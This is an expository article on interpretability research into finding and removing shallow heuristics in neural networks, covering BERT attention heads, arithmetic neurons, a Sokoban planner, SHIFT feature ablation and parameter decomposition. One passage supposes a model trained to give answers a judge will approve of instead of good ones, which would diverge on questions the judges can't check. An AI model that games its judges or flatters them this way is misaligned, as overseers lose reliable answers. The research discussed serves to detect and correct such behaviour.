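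Researchers disagree about how much the right angle proves. In an earlier debate about similar illusions, Wu and colleagues argued that a genuine representation may overlap with directions that later layers ignore, so an intervention that uses those directions isn't necessarily false. Sutter and colleagues accept that right angles are only one sign. They object more broadly that the swap test accepts any pair of directions that meets their conditions, including pairs with no connection in the model, so passing it is weak evidence by itself.

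### Labels that describe the wrong thing

A feature can also be real but mislabeled. Researchers usually label a sparse autoencoder feature using the texts on which it is most active, which show when the feature appears but not how it affects the output. They often check the label by steering, which means adding some amount of the feature to the model's activations and reading what the model writes. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, found that a single such test can mislead.

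In the small chat model Qwen3-1.7B, one feature was most active where the model said it had no feelings or opinions because it is an AI, so "AI self-disclaimer" was the natural label. Without steering, the model gave such disclaimers in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. Adding a large amount of the feature eliminated the disclaimers, although the label suggested they would become more frequent. At an intermediate setting, the model sometimes wrote coherently in the voice of a contemplative philosopher. The label described the text that accompanies the feature at its usual strength, but adding the feature had a broader effect.

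Testing features one at a time missed an effect that appeared when three were suppressed together. The self-disclaimer feature and two others, labelled "philosophy of mind" and "wonder", each seemed to control much the same style of talking, and suppressing any one of them left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact. When the researchers suppressed all three, the instructions lost their content and filled with placeholder words. Someone relying on the labels and the single tests would have expected to remove a style of talking, but would have damaged the model's ability to write a recipe. A strict detector flagged this effect in 7 of 72 answers when the three features were suppressed, compared with 6 of 2,400 when random directions disturbed the model's activity by the same amount.

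Before removing a feature because of its label, researchers should steer it at several strengths in both directions, test it together with the other features due for removal, and compare the results with those from random directions of matched size. The choice of damage measure also matters, because the usual detectors, which look for loops and abnormal length, detected no degeneration in some settings where the model's vocabulary variety had fallen to a third of its normal level.

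## Judging what useful ability rests on a heuristic

Once researchers have located a heuristic, they need to know what else depends on it. A heuristic may compete with the computation the designers intended. In a bird classifier, for example, one computation might respond to the background and another to the bird, with both adding to the score for "waterbird". If researchers removed the background computation, the classifier would rely on the bird alone and make fewer mistakes on images where the background is misleading.

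A heuristic may instead supply inputs to the intended computation. "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor", but to see this a reader has to find the doctor and the actor in both sentences and compare their roles. A network could use a single component to match the repeated words, then use the result both in a crude rule that many shared words mean entailment and in the careful comparison of roles. Removing the component would also destroy the careful comparison. Removing heuristics helped when researchers applied SHIFT to a text classifier, but a detailed study of BERT found that better behaviour depended on a heuristic.

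### Nine attention heads in BERT

Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024), in *The Heuristic Core*, trained BERT on MNLI, the natural language inference dataset, and kept training it after its accuracy on MNLI levelled off. Its accuracy on parts of HANS, the cue-reversed test for that task, began to rise only after that. By the end, it scored 86.7% on the HANS pairs that swap subject and object, where the BERT in the original HANS study had scored zero. The newly trained model had therefore learned something better than the word-overlap rule, at least for some sentences.

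To find the parts responsible, the researchers trained pruning masks over BERT's attention heads and its MLP layers, which process each position in the text separately. They repeated the search with 12 random seeds. The masks never removed an MLP layer, so the subnetworks differed only in their attention heads. With half the components removed, all 12 subnetworks stayed within about three percentage points of the full model on MNLI, but their accuracy on one HANS test ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%. With 70% removed, the subnetworks still scored 74% to 76% on MNLI but got almost every cue-reversed pair wrong.

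Bhaskar and colleagues' results contradict one possible explanation, that BERT contains separate shallow and general subnetworks that compete during training. Studies of small networks on algorithmic tasks have found such competition. If it occurred in BERT, the shallow and general subnetworks would share few components, and the model would need fewer components once the general one became dominant. Instead, nine attention heads appeared in every subnetwork, including those that followed the heuristic completely. If 12 random masks each kept 30% of BERT's 144 heads, the expected number of heads common to all would be about 0.00008 (144 × 0.3¹²). The smallest subnetwork able to match the model on cue-reversed pairs also grew sharply as the model learned to handle them.

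The researchers call the nine heads the heuristic core. Four of them attend mainly to words that occur in both sentences. Others attend to the previous word, the next word or the marker that separates the sentences. All nine were already in the subnetworks found just before BERT began to generalise. The model seems to have learned these simple operations first and then added heads that use their results.

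The researchers tested this by ablating core heads from the full model. The table shows some of the results, with accuracy in per cent. In all four HANS tests, the premise does not entail the hypothesis.

| Heads ablated | MNLI | Subject and object swapped | Added prepositional phrase | Clause after "if" | Clause after a verb such as "believed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 | 86.7 | 73.5 | 33.0 | 33.4 |
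| Layer 4, head 0 | 82.9 | 45.4 | 41.8 | 21.2 | 12.7 |
| Layer 8, head 11 | 81.0 | 88.3 | 76.5 | 37.6 | 34.1 |
| Layer 10, head 10 | 81.5 | 84.7 | 72.2 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| Three heads together (layers 2, 3 and 4) | 80.4 | 3.6 | 11.1 | 20.1 | 4.7 |

Ablating three of the nine heads lowered accuracy on MNLI by only 2.9 points but reduced accuracy on swapped sentences from 86.7% to 3.6%. Since "no entailment" is the right answer to every pair in that test, the damaged model must have answered "entailment" about 96% of the time. It was following the overlap rule almost perfectly, even though the researchers had removed heads that detect overlap. Evidently, other parts of the network could still produce the rule's answers, but the model had lost the ability to correct them.

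Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that ablating the heuristic components can't make the model more robust. This holds for the heads in the early layers, but the table shows a partial exception for head 10 in layer 10. Ablating that head raised accuracy by 8.1 points on clauses after "if" and by about 5 on clauses after a verb, but lowered accuracy by 1.8 points on MNLI and slightly on the other two tests. So a group of components from the shallow subnetworks can include some that better behaviour depends on and others that partly hinder it.

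The same early heads also mattered on a second task, deciding whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. Eight heads appeared in every subnetwork for this task, and five of them also belonged to the core for MNLI. Ablating head 0 in layer 4 lowered accuracy on a cue-reversed test from 14.8% to 3.3%. The researchers suggest that BERT may already have had heads for detecting repeated words before it was trained on either task. If so, deleting them to correct its behavior on one task could damage its performance on others.

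### Evidence from larger models

The results also held for RoBERTa and, with some differences, for GPT-2, an early model that generates text. But Bhaskar and colleagues caution that models with 7 billion or more parameters (adjustable weights) might learn to generalise differently. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment at that size, so the evidence on such models is indirect.

Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, come closest, with language models of up to 1 billion parameters. They looked for the weights that predict the next word from the current word alone, a simple rule that language models learn early in training. To find them, they trained masks over individual weights until the remaining subnetwork imitated a table of word-pair frequencies. About 10 million weights were enough, whatever the size of the model. In Pythia 1B, a subnetwork with 0.17% of the weights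 (excluding those that convert words to and from internal activity) reproduced the pattern of the table's errors with a correlation of 0.959.

The subnetwork remained long after the full model had learned to make better predictions, and ablating it from the finished model drastically reduced performance. Those better predictions had come to depend partly on a rule that would perform very poorly by itself. Later in training, the subnetwork needed more weights to imitate the table equally well, perhaps because the model had adapted some of the original weights to subtler predictions.

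Masks over individual weights can create a rule instead of finding one already in the model. Chang and Bergen got fairly good word-pair subnetworks even from models with random weights, particularly when they added word representations from a trained model. The ablation result is therefore more informative than the subnetwork's existence. But it doesn't show what would happen to a misleading rule in a larger model, because every text supports the word-pair rule, whereas the overlap rule misleads on certain sentences.

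### Networks as collections of heuristics

Both studies describe heuristics underneath something more capable. *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is*, an online essay, goes further and suggests that the capable part also consists of heuristics. It proposes that networks learn many simple, local functions and generalise by combining them in new ways. It uses "heuristic" broadly, to cover recalling which city the Eiffel Tower is in as well as following a misleading cue. The essay allows that networks may plan or search, but suggests that these processes are also built from heuristics. It quotes the alignment researcher Rohin Shah, who expected heuristics to become more general as systems improved without separating into "an objective function, a world model, and search".

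The most detailed evidence comes from arithmetic, which has an exact general method that a network could in principle have learned. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four language models, including versions of Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They gave the models short problems such as "226 − 68 =" and swapped activations between problems to find which components affected the answer. In the 8-billion-parameter model, a few attention heads carry the numbers and the operator to the final position, and the MLP layers in the second half of the network produce the answer there.

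Within those layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to account for most of the performance on each operation. Many of these neurons responded to a simple numerical pattern. One was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of answers in that range. Others responded to patterns in a single operand, such as whether it was even. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one such pattern.

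A simplified example shows how imprecise rules can combine to give an exact answer. Suppose one neuron raises the scores of results from 150 to 180, another raises the scores of results from 140 to 165, and a third raises the scores of results that end in 8. Only 158 fits all three rules, so it gets the highest score. If someone deletes the first neuron, 148 ties with 158. The first rule could not solve the problem alone, but without it the network cannot choose between 148 and 158.

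Ablations in the real models fit this picture. When the researchers removed all the neurons for one type of rule, accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 points on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems. Other rules still favoured the right answer, so accuracy didn't collapse. The researchers also followed the training of one model, Pythia-6.9B. There they selected neurons from all the rules that applied to a given problem, and ablating 25 per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage from the first checkpoint with good arithmetic onwards. They found no sign of an earlier or competing algorithm.

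Removing the heuristics from these models would also remove their ability to do arithmetic. The result may not extend to other kinds of arithmetic, since these models treat a number such as 226 as one unit. A model that reads numbers digit by digit might learn something closer to the column method taught in schools. Nikankin and colleagues also chose the categories of heuristic by looking at the neurons, so their expectations may have shaped what they found.

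*(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* acknowledges a deeper problem with the general view. Any computation can be broken into simple functions if the number of functions is unlimited, so some versions of the view are consistent with every possible observation. Researchers are also more likely to notice simple rules than complicated structures. The arithmetic study's account can be proved wrong, because it predicts which problems the model will do worse on when particular neurons are removed, but it covers only one narrow skill.

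### A network that plans

A network that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, is the best evidence that networks can do more than react to patterns. A bad push can make a level impossible to finish, so the player has to look ahead. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a probe to predict future box movements from the internal activity of a 1.29-million-parameter network. The probe predicted more than 90% of these movements 50 steps before they happened.

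They then changed the activity so that the probe indicated a different direction for a box. The box moved in that direction in 49.3% of cases. Many of the failures involved pushes that would have ruined the level. When they tried every alternative direction and counted a success if any worked without trapping a box, the success rate rose to 82.5%. The activity therefore helps determine the moves as well as predict them.

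The plan also improves with time. Giving the network six extra rounds of computation before its first move raised its success rate by 4.7%. Without these rounds, the agent sometimes walks in a circle near the start of a level without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. The plan improved faster during these circles than at other times, and about three-quarters of the early circles disappeared when the agent was given the six extra rounds first. The agent seems to have learned in training to delay when its plan is unfinished.

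Whether this counts as search is less clear. Taufeeque and colleagues define search as generating several plans, estimating the value of each and choosing the best. In 2024 they could not find a representation of each plan's value and concluded with low confidence that the network does not search in this sense. Their later *Path Channels* study examined the same network in more detail and reached a different conclusion. Targets create positive activity and obstacles create negative activity, and this activity spreads along possible routes. Where two routes conflict, the one with stronger activity suppresses the other. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a conference talk by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, describes this activity as "sort of a value function" and the network as a concrete example of a learned optimiser.

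The signal differs from the training reward. Training subtracted 0.1 points for each step, but the network's activity does not represent the length of a route. The network usually takes the shorter route because its activity spreads a few squares at a time and tends to connect the box and the target sooner along that route. Taufeeque and colleagues exploited this mechanism to make the agent take the longer of two routes. The difference is harmless in ordinary levels, but it means the network's planner contains a learned substitute for one part of the training objective.

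### Keeping the search and discarding the rules

Ruthenis thinks gradient descent would not discard a model's old rules while keeping its search. An engineer could do this by hand only if the search procedure could work without the rules, and nobody has found such a procedure in the arithmetic models or the Sokoban network.

The arithmetic models have no known method of doing arithmetic apart from their rules, so deleting all the rules would leave them unable to answer. An engineer could still correct individual rules or train the model to do arithmetic another way. If most abilities work like this, editing can improve a network's heuristics only piece by piece.

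The Sokoban network has a planner made of local rules. Some rules extend a route by one square in the same direction, others add a turn, and others stop the route at a wall. The rules that go straight are stronger than those that turn, so the network tends to turn only when it has to. The same channels hold the plan, the value-like signal and the results of the rules for how moves change positions. When Taufeeque and colleagues erased what 59 of these plan channels had stored from earlier steps, the solve rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the network's other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen plan channels lowered it by 41.3%.

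Deleting the channels that contain the network's preferences would therefore damage its ability to plan for any goal. Redirecting the planner might be easier. The network builds routes from the squares it represents as targets, so changing which squares it represents that way should make much the same machinery plan routes to different squares. This would keep the rules and change the goal they serve, which is closer to how researchers redirected the maze-solving agent by editing its representation of the cheese. It would still apply only to a planner for one kind of puzzle. The general-purpose search in Ruthenis's argument might be easier to separate from the rules around it, but there is no example to examine.

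### Why skills share components

Heuristics and useful abilities overlap partly because networks build complicated skills from simpler ones. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) demonstrated this in *On the creation of narrow AI* with a task about parity, which is whether a string of zeros and ones has an odd or even number of ones. Each simple problem was to find the parity of a particular group of four digits. The combined problem was to find the parity of all 16 digits in four such groups.

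When the training data included both kinds of problem, 27 of 40 networks learned the combined one. When it contained only the combined problem, none of the 40 learned it, even after 2 billion examples. The likely reason is that the successful networks first compute the parity of each group and then combine the four results. Deleting the part of such a network that handles one group would also ruin the combined skill, because the total parity can't be determined without all four results.

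Skills can also share components when neither builds on the other. Ordinary training doesn't reward a network for keeping different skills in different neurons, and a network that represents more features than it has neurons has to spread each feature across several of them. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two unrelated families of parity problems and pruned the neurons that mattered least to one family. After a little more training, the pruned networks could often recover some ability on the other family. The amount of overlap varied with the random starting weights, so the same edit might leave other skills intact in one network and damage them in another.

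They found something similar in Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model. They removed the neurons that seemed least important for predicting Python code, then trained the model to recover. It performed about as well as a model from which they had removed neurons at random. A more sophisticated way of choosing neurons might have done better, but their method could not identify a separate set of neurons for Python.

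Attempts to locate a skill in a model can find components that matter almost as much for other skills. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) found circuits for six tasks, including addition, logic and school science questions, in five language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The circuits were made up of whole attention heads and MLP layers. On average, ablating a task's own circuit reduced performance on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit, or 5.4 points more with a second method of scoring components. The circuits for different tasks consisted largely of the same MLP layers.

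Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their task, but they varied from one example to the next. In the circuit for a typical example, only about 4% of the neurons recurred in at least half of the examples, compared with 78% to 89% for the larger components. Removing whole heads and layers is therefore likely to damage other abilities, while removing a small set of neurons may miss those that produce the same behaviour on other inputs. The two scoring methods' selections for the same task also overlapped less than one method's selections for different tasks.

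*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) identified a few "universal heads" in several Llama and Qwen models, usually in the first or second layer. Ablating them lowered performance on many unrelated tasks and often made the model repeat itself or produce degenerate text. If a search for a heuristic returned one of these heads, its large effect on the heuristic would be weak evidence that it was a good target for removal.

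It might seem safer to remove only the parts of a network that few inputs use. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tried this to stop a language model with 7 billion parameters from reciting passages of its training data. They wrote each weight matrix W in the chosen layers as a sum of simple pieces:

W = Σ Cᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ

Each vⱼ is a direction in the activity entering the matrix, and each uᵢ is a direction in the gradients at its output. Cᵢⱼ is the size of the piece that connects them. The researchers used the product λᵢμⱼ to estimate how much each piece matters across many texts. Here λᵢ measures how strongly the gradients vary along uᵢ, and μⱼ measures how strongly the activity varies along vⱼ. They kept the pieces with the largest products until those products made up 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero.

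The edit reduced exact recitation of memorised passages from 99.9% to 3.4%. Performance stayed at 95–106% of its original level on logical reasoning and 93–99% on questions with the source text supplied, but fell to 74–86% on factual questions without a source and 66–74% on mathematics. In one word problem, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original, up to "20 + 80 + 160", and then gave 220 instead of 260.

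Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model either memorised the arithmetic problems or solves them using directions that are useful for little else. The second explanation fits Nikankin and colleagues' finding that individual neurons each help with a limited range of arithmetic problems. Factual recall showed a similar pattern, with little loss of knowledge about common relations, such as the largest city in a country, but a 78% fall in accuracy on the chief executives of companies. A component that few inputs use may still be essential for those inputs, so rarity alone is a poor reason to remove it.

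### A trial ablation

Ablation is easy to reverse, so researchers can test a proposed removal before they change any weights. They first measure the model's accuracy on an ordinary test and on a cue-reversed test. They then switch off the candidate components, preferably by setting them to their average activity, and measure both again. For an agent, they measure success in levels like those used in training and in levels where the proxy leads away from the intended goal. There are four main outcomes.

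| Ordinary accuracy | Cue-reversed accuracy | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds | Rises | The heuristic competes with a better rule that the model already has | Consider removal |
| Falls | Rises | The cue was providing some of the ordinary accuracy, or the component also does useful work | Test examples that lack the cue |
| Holds | Falls | The component supplies inputs to the better rule | Keep it |
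| Falls | Falls | Many abilities depend on the component | Keep it, or look for a smaller part to remove |

The three early heads in BERT belong in the third row, if ordinary accuracy can be said to hold after a loss of 2.9 points on MNLI. Someone who looked only at ordinary accuracy would have considered their removal a success. Head 10 in layer 10 is closest to the second row when tested on clauses after "if", but it belongs in the fourth when tested on swapped sentences. A single cue-reversed test can therefore give the wrong answer, so researchers should use several that break the cue in different ways.

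A fall in ordinary accuracy may be acceptable if the lost points came from the cue. Researchers can check this by measuring accuracy on examples where the cue is absent. If accuracy holds on those examples, the model has lost only the help it got from the cue, but if it falls, the component was also doing something else. The ordinary test should also cover a range of abilities. The edit to remove memorised text reduced arithmetic performance, which a test of logical reasoning would have missed.

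As in steering tests, random components provide a baseline. Li and Subramani drew theirs from outside the circuit and matched the circuit's components in number and type. Small differences may be due to chance. Each HANS test in the BERT study has 1,000 pairs, so an accuracy of 86.7% has a margin of error of about two points either way. The 1.6-point gain on swapped sentences after ablating head 11 in layer 8 could easily be noise, but the 83-point loss is too large to be.

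If neither score changes, a duplicate component may still carry the heuristic, so researchers should also ablate components in groups. In BERT, removing each of the three early heads alone lowered the score on swapped sentences by 16.4, 18.1 and 41.3 points, a total of 75.8, but removing them together lowered it by 83.1.

The test is least informative early in training, when removal would be most useful according to Ruthenis's argument. It can show that a heuristic supports a better rule only if the model has already learned that rule. Just before BERT began to generalise, its accuracy on cue-reversed pairs could not have fallen much further, so ablating the core heads would probably have looked harmless, even though its later ability came to depend on them. A researcher at that stage could keep a copy of the original model, train both it and the ablated model further, and compare what they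 learn.

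## Cutting out features, neurons or weight components

In BERT, switching off the attention heads behind a heuristic also destroyed the better rule that used them. A more precise cut might remove only the heuristic. Researchers have tried removing individual neurons, components of the weights, and features found by a sparse autoencoder (an auxiliary network that splits a model's activity into readable directions). The most direct evidence that such a cut can improve a model's answers comes from SHIFT, which removes features, but the test it was given turned out to be easy. Some newer edits to weight components are very precise, but they have mostly been used on memorised text and other simple associations, not misleading heuristics.

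### SHIFT, step by step

Most methods for correcting a heuristic need labelled examples in which the cue gives the wrong answer. Marks and colleagues designed SHIFT (Spurious Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming) for cases where no such examples are available, partly with alignment in mind. Suppose people reward a model for answers they approve of, on questions they can judge correctly. "Give a good answer" and "give an answer the judge will approve of" then earn the same reward during training and differ only later, on questions the judges can't check. Because no training label separates the two, a correction has to depend on how the model reaches its answers.

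The test used Bias in Bios, a collection of short professional biographies labelled by profession and gender. Marks and colleagues built a training set containing only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. Their test set had equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses.

1. **Train the classifier.** They fitted a simple linear classifier to the internal activity of Pythia-70M, using the biased training set.
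2. **Find its circuit.** They estimated each feature's indirect effect on −log C(y|x), where C(y|x) is the probability the classifier gives to the correct label y for biography x. The resulting circuit had 67 features.
3. **Judge each feature.** They read the passages of general text on which the feature was most active, and looked at which words became more or less likely when they switched it off. They judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant to profession. Some of these, for example, promoted words associated with women in biographies of women.
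4. **Ablate the irrelevant features.** Ablating a set S of features replaces the activity x with x − Σ fᵢ(x)vᵢ, summed over the features in S, where fᵢ(x) is a feature's strength and vᵢ its direction. The autoencoder's error term stays, along with any information about gender in it.
5. **Retrain briefly.** This step is optional. They trained the edited classifier a little more on the same biased data.

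The table gives percentage accuracy on the balanced test set. "Gender" is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, counting "professor" as male and "nurse" as female, so a classifier that ignores gender should score about 50.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| After ablating 55 features | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
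| After ablation and retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 features chosen using balanced labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons chosen using balanced labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced labels | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The original classifier had mostly learned to detect gender. Ablation alone removed nearly all of its dependence on gender, and retraining brought the classifier close to one trained on balanced labels. Retraining did no harm even though gender still predicted the labels in the biased data, presumably because the classifier had little information about gender left to use and plenty about profession.

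Marks and colleagues also compared features chosen by human judgement with an automatic choice of the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender on the balanced set. The automatic choice required the labels that SHIFT is meant to do without. Profession accuracy was the same for both, but worst-group accuracy was 13 points higher with the human choice. The researchers tried choosing neurons by human judgement but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. Removing 55 neurons chosen using the balanced labels still left the classifier heavily dependent on gender.

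SHIFT may have succeeded where ablation in BERT failed because the classifier's better rule did not depend on the heuristic. Pythia had learned about nursing and universities from ordinary text before anyone trained the classifier, so the classifier only had to switch from one kind of information to another. In BERT, the better rule used the output of the heads that detected overlapping words.

### Deleting the words instead

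Critics of the test found a much simpler fix. They deleted pronouns, possessives and gendered titles from the biographies, then trained a classifier on the same biased selection of people. It reached 93.7% profession accuracy and 89.2% worst-group accuracy, about the same as SHIFT with retraining, and the method didn't require training an autoencoder or interpreting features. The comparison slightly favors word deletion, because this classifier used activity from an earlier layer of Pythia than the original classifier did. At the original layer, word deletion gave 86.5% profession accuracy.

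The critics also checked which of the 55 features mattered most. Ten of them came directly after the embedding, which turns each word into numbers before the network combines any words. Ablating only those ten gave 85.6% profession accuracy and 72.3% worst-group accuracy, compared with 84% and 58.5% for ablating only the other 45. Much of SHIFT's success therefore came from features that are little more than detectors for particular words. With a different model, the critics trained a good classifier on the embeddings alone.

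These results are mainly a criticism of the benchmark. A method that recognised only words like "she" and "Mrs" would pass it, so passing is weak evidence that SHIFT can remove a heuristic that responds to something more abstract. The critics don't conclude that SHIFT is a bad method.

Another possible advantage of SHIFT is that it is supposed to let a person discover the cue by reading the features, whereas word deletion works only for someone who already knows that the cue is gender. This advantage is limited in this dataset, because a list of the words that best predict the label would have revealed the cue just as well. It matters more for cues that no list of words can capture. For example, flattering and helpful answers may use much the same vocabulary, but a person might still recognise a feature for flattery. Demonstrating this advantage would take a test in which word deletion fails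 and feature ablation succeeds.

### Replacing the human judge

Reading features by hand is slow, so researchers have automated SHIFT, mainly to compare sparse autoencoders with one another. If an autoencoder separates gender cleanly from everything else, ablating its gender features should correct the classifier without other damage. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, ranked each feature a by its effect on the classifier:

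I(a) = (d · P)(ā₁ − ā₀)

Here d is the feature's direction, P is the classifier's weights, and ā₁ and ā₀ are the feature's average strengths on the two classes. A feature ranks highly if it pushes the classifier towards one answer and is also more active on one class than on the other. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then read examples for each of the top features and rated how closely the feature related to gender and to profession. Its agreement with human ratings was only moderate (Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession). The final score is

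S = (A_ablated − A_biased) / (A_oracle − A_biased)

where A_biased and A_ablated are the classifier's accuracies on balanced data before and after ablation, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a classifier trained on the right labels. For the original SHIFT experiment, S would be (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86 before retraining. The 55 neurons would score 0.44. The features chosen with balanced labels would also score 0.86, although their worst-group accuracy was much lower than with the human choice, so the score misses a difference that matters.

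The researchers added a second dataset of product reviews, in which the classifier should ignore either the product category or the rating. They also tried ablating the features that contributed most to a classifier for the unwanted signal, without using a language model to filter them. This took seconds, and scores with and without the filter correlated closely (r = 0.81). But the fast version requires labels for the unwanted signal, which removes the main advantage of SHIFT.

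*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) made the test part of a standard suite and compared more than 200 autoencoders of seven types. Most types got worse at removing the unwanted signal as they grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, probably because a larger autoencoder splits one concept into many narrow features, so ablating 20 of them removes less of the concept. In a related problem called absorption, more specific features take over some of a general feature's cases. For example, a feature for words starting with S might be active on 95% of them and inactive on the rest, so deleting it would leave the heuristic working on the remaining 5%. One type, the Matryoshka autoencoder, generally improved with size. It learns broad and narrow features together, which seems to keep broad concepts from being split.

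A later audit casts doubt on rankings from this test. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) generated artificial activity from 16,384 known features to measure how well autoencoders recovered them. A perfect autoencoder, built by hand from those features, scored lower on the automated SHIFT test than 11 of 35 trained ones. Among the trained autoencoders, better ones tended to score higher when the test ablated 10 features (a rank correlation of +0.65 between score and true quality) but lower when it ablated 500 (−0.64).

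On a real language model, two of four autoencoders scored lower as training progressed, even with only 10 features ablated. Chanin, who had also worked on *SAEBench*, advises against using the test. The Matryoshka design also did well on several other measures, so the evidence for it doesn't depend on this test alone. Anyone choosing an autoencoder to remove a heuristic would do better to try the candidates on the actual model, with examples that reverse the cue, than to rely on this benchmark.

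### Pruning the most influential neurons

A practical advantage of neurons over features is that every network already has them. Ordinary pruning shrinks a network by deleting the neurons that matter least. In *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models*, Ali, Katz and colleagues (2025) instead deleted some of the most influential neurons. They suspected that these neurons exploit patterns peculiar to one dataset and make the model confident for bad reasons.

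To measure a neuron's influence, they scaled its weight from zero up to its trained value ŵ and averaged the effect on M, the score of the model's preferred answer:

influence = ŵ × ∫₀¹ (∂M/∂w at w = αŵ) dα

This is the integrated-gradients method applied to weights. It needs no labels, because M is the score of whichever answer the model prefers, right or wrong. The researchers averaged the influence over ten examples of a task. They then tried deleting the top 5%, 10% and so on up to 40% of the neurons in one layer at a time, and kept the layer and percentage that gave the best accuracy. The table shows test accuracy (%) for Llama 2 7B.

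| Task | Original | Random pruning | Targeted pruning | Full retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence inference | 63.1 | 63.2 | 63.8 | 90.1 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9 | 44.1 | 49.7 | – |
| Film review sentiment (SST2) | 88.6 | 88.7 | 93.5 | 96.7 |
| Yes/no questions (BoolQ) | 70.5 | 70.5 | 78.1 | 88.8 |
| Cause and effect (COPA) | 70.8 | 66.0 | 74.4 | – |

Three newer models of similar size also improved on every task, by 0.6 to 10.3 points. Surprisingly, deleting a model's most influential neurons in some layer improved its performance. The choice of neurons matters, since random pruning did not help.

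The results are much weaker as evidence about heuristics. The search over layers and percentages selects whatever raises accuracy on a given task, and it needs labels. For a model with 32 layers, it covers 256 combinations, and ten examples are too few to reliably tell the better ones apart. The gains on separate test data show that the choice was not pure luck, but they don't show what the deleted neurons had been doing. Those neurons might have carried a shallow rule about the content, or only a bias, such as one toward a particular answer format. A cue-reversed test would help distinguish these explanations. For Llama 2, the gain was smallest on sentence inference, where researchers have documented shallow heuristics most thoroughly.

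Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons of the kind that Ali and colleagues pruned, so even their smallest deletion removes about 700 of them. Neurons usually take part in several computations, so a deletion that improves answers to yes/no questions could damage abilities that those questions don't test.

### Splitting the weights themselves

Features describe the information passing through a network. The weights determine what the network does with it. Parameter decomposition splits each weight matrix W into simple components that researchers can inspect, change or delete separately:

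W = Σ U_c V_cᵀ + Δ

Each component reads one direction V_c from the incoming activity and writes one direction U_c to the output. The remainder Δ is whatever the components don't capture.

Suppose a small bird classifier represents a watery background as the activity (1, 1) and webbed feet as (1, −1). Its weights for the "waterbird" score are (3, −1), so water adds 3 − 1 = 2 to the score and webbed feet add 3 + 1 = 4. These weights are the sum of two components, (1, 1), which responds only to water, and (2, −2), which responds only to feet. Deleting the first component reduces the effect of water to 0 and leaves the effect of feet at 4. Deleting either individual weight instead changes both effects without removing the effect of water. Deleting the first weight changes the effects of water and feet to −1 and 1, and deleting the second makes both effects 3.

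Any matrix has endlessly many decompositions, and most of them are meaningless. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, impose four requirements to find a useful one:

- The components must add up to the original weights, with as small a remainder as possible.
- The network should need only a few components for any one input.
- Each component should be simple. One that reads and writes a single direction is already fairly simple, and a penalty on frequent use discourages components that combine unrelated jobs.
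- Switching off the components that an input doesn't need, partly or completely and in any combination, should leave the output unchanged.

The last requirement rules out a kind of decomposition that reveals nothing about how the network works. Such a decomposition has one component for every training example, each reproducing the model's output on that example alone, and a final component that makes the sum correct. It needs only one component per input, but switching on some of the others would change the output.

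To enforce the requirement, an auxiliary network estimates the importance g of each component for each input, from 0 to 1. Training multiplies each component by a number between g and 1, so a component with g = 1 stays fully on and one with g = 0 can take any strength from 0 to 1. Some of these numbers are random, and others come from a search for the values that do the most damage. This method is called VPD (adversarial parameter decomposition).

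Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They found about 10,000 active components, of which the model needed 205 on average at each position in a text. The model's prediction loss was 2.71 originally, 2.72 with all the components but no remainder, and 2.94 with only the components that the auxiliary network judged necessary. The increase to 2.94 is larger than it looks, because the original model had reached that loss after about 12% of its training. A long enough search could also find combinations of supposedly unnecessary components whose removal changed the output drastically. So even if components can be deleted safely one at a time, deleting many of them together may not be safe.

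### How precise are edits to weight components?

Bushnaq and colleagues tested their decomposition by changing which emoticons the model writes. They found a component that was active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly at all on colons elsewhere. They replaced its writing direction with one that favours the letter "o" and left its reading direction unchanged. The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

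For comparison, they trained a LoRA, a small addition to the same weight matrix, to do the same thing. With 947 training examples, the LoRA balanced the intended change against side effects better than the hand edit. With only ten examples, it had smaller side effects on the text around emoticons but larger ones on text in general. The researchers call the experiment preliminary and say they picked an easy case.

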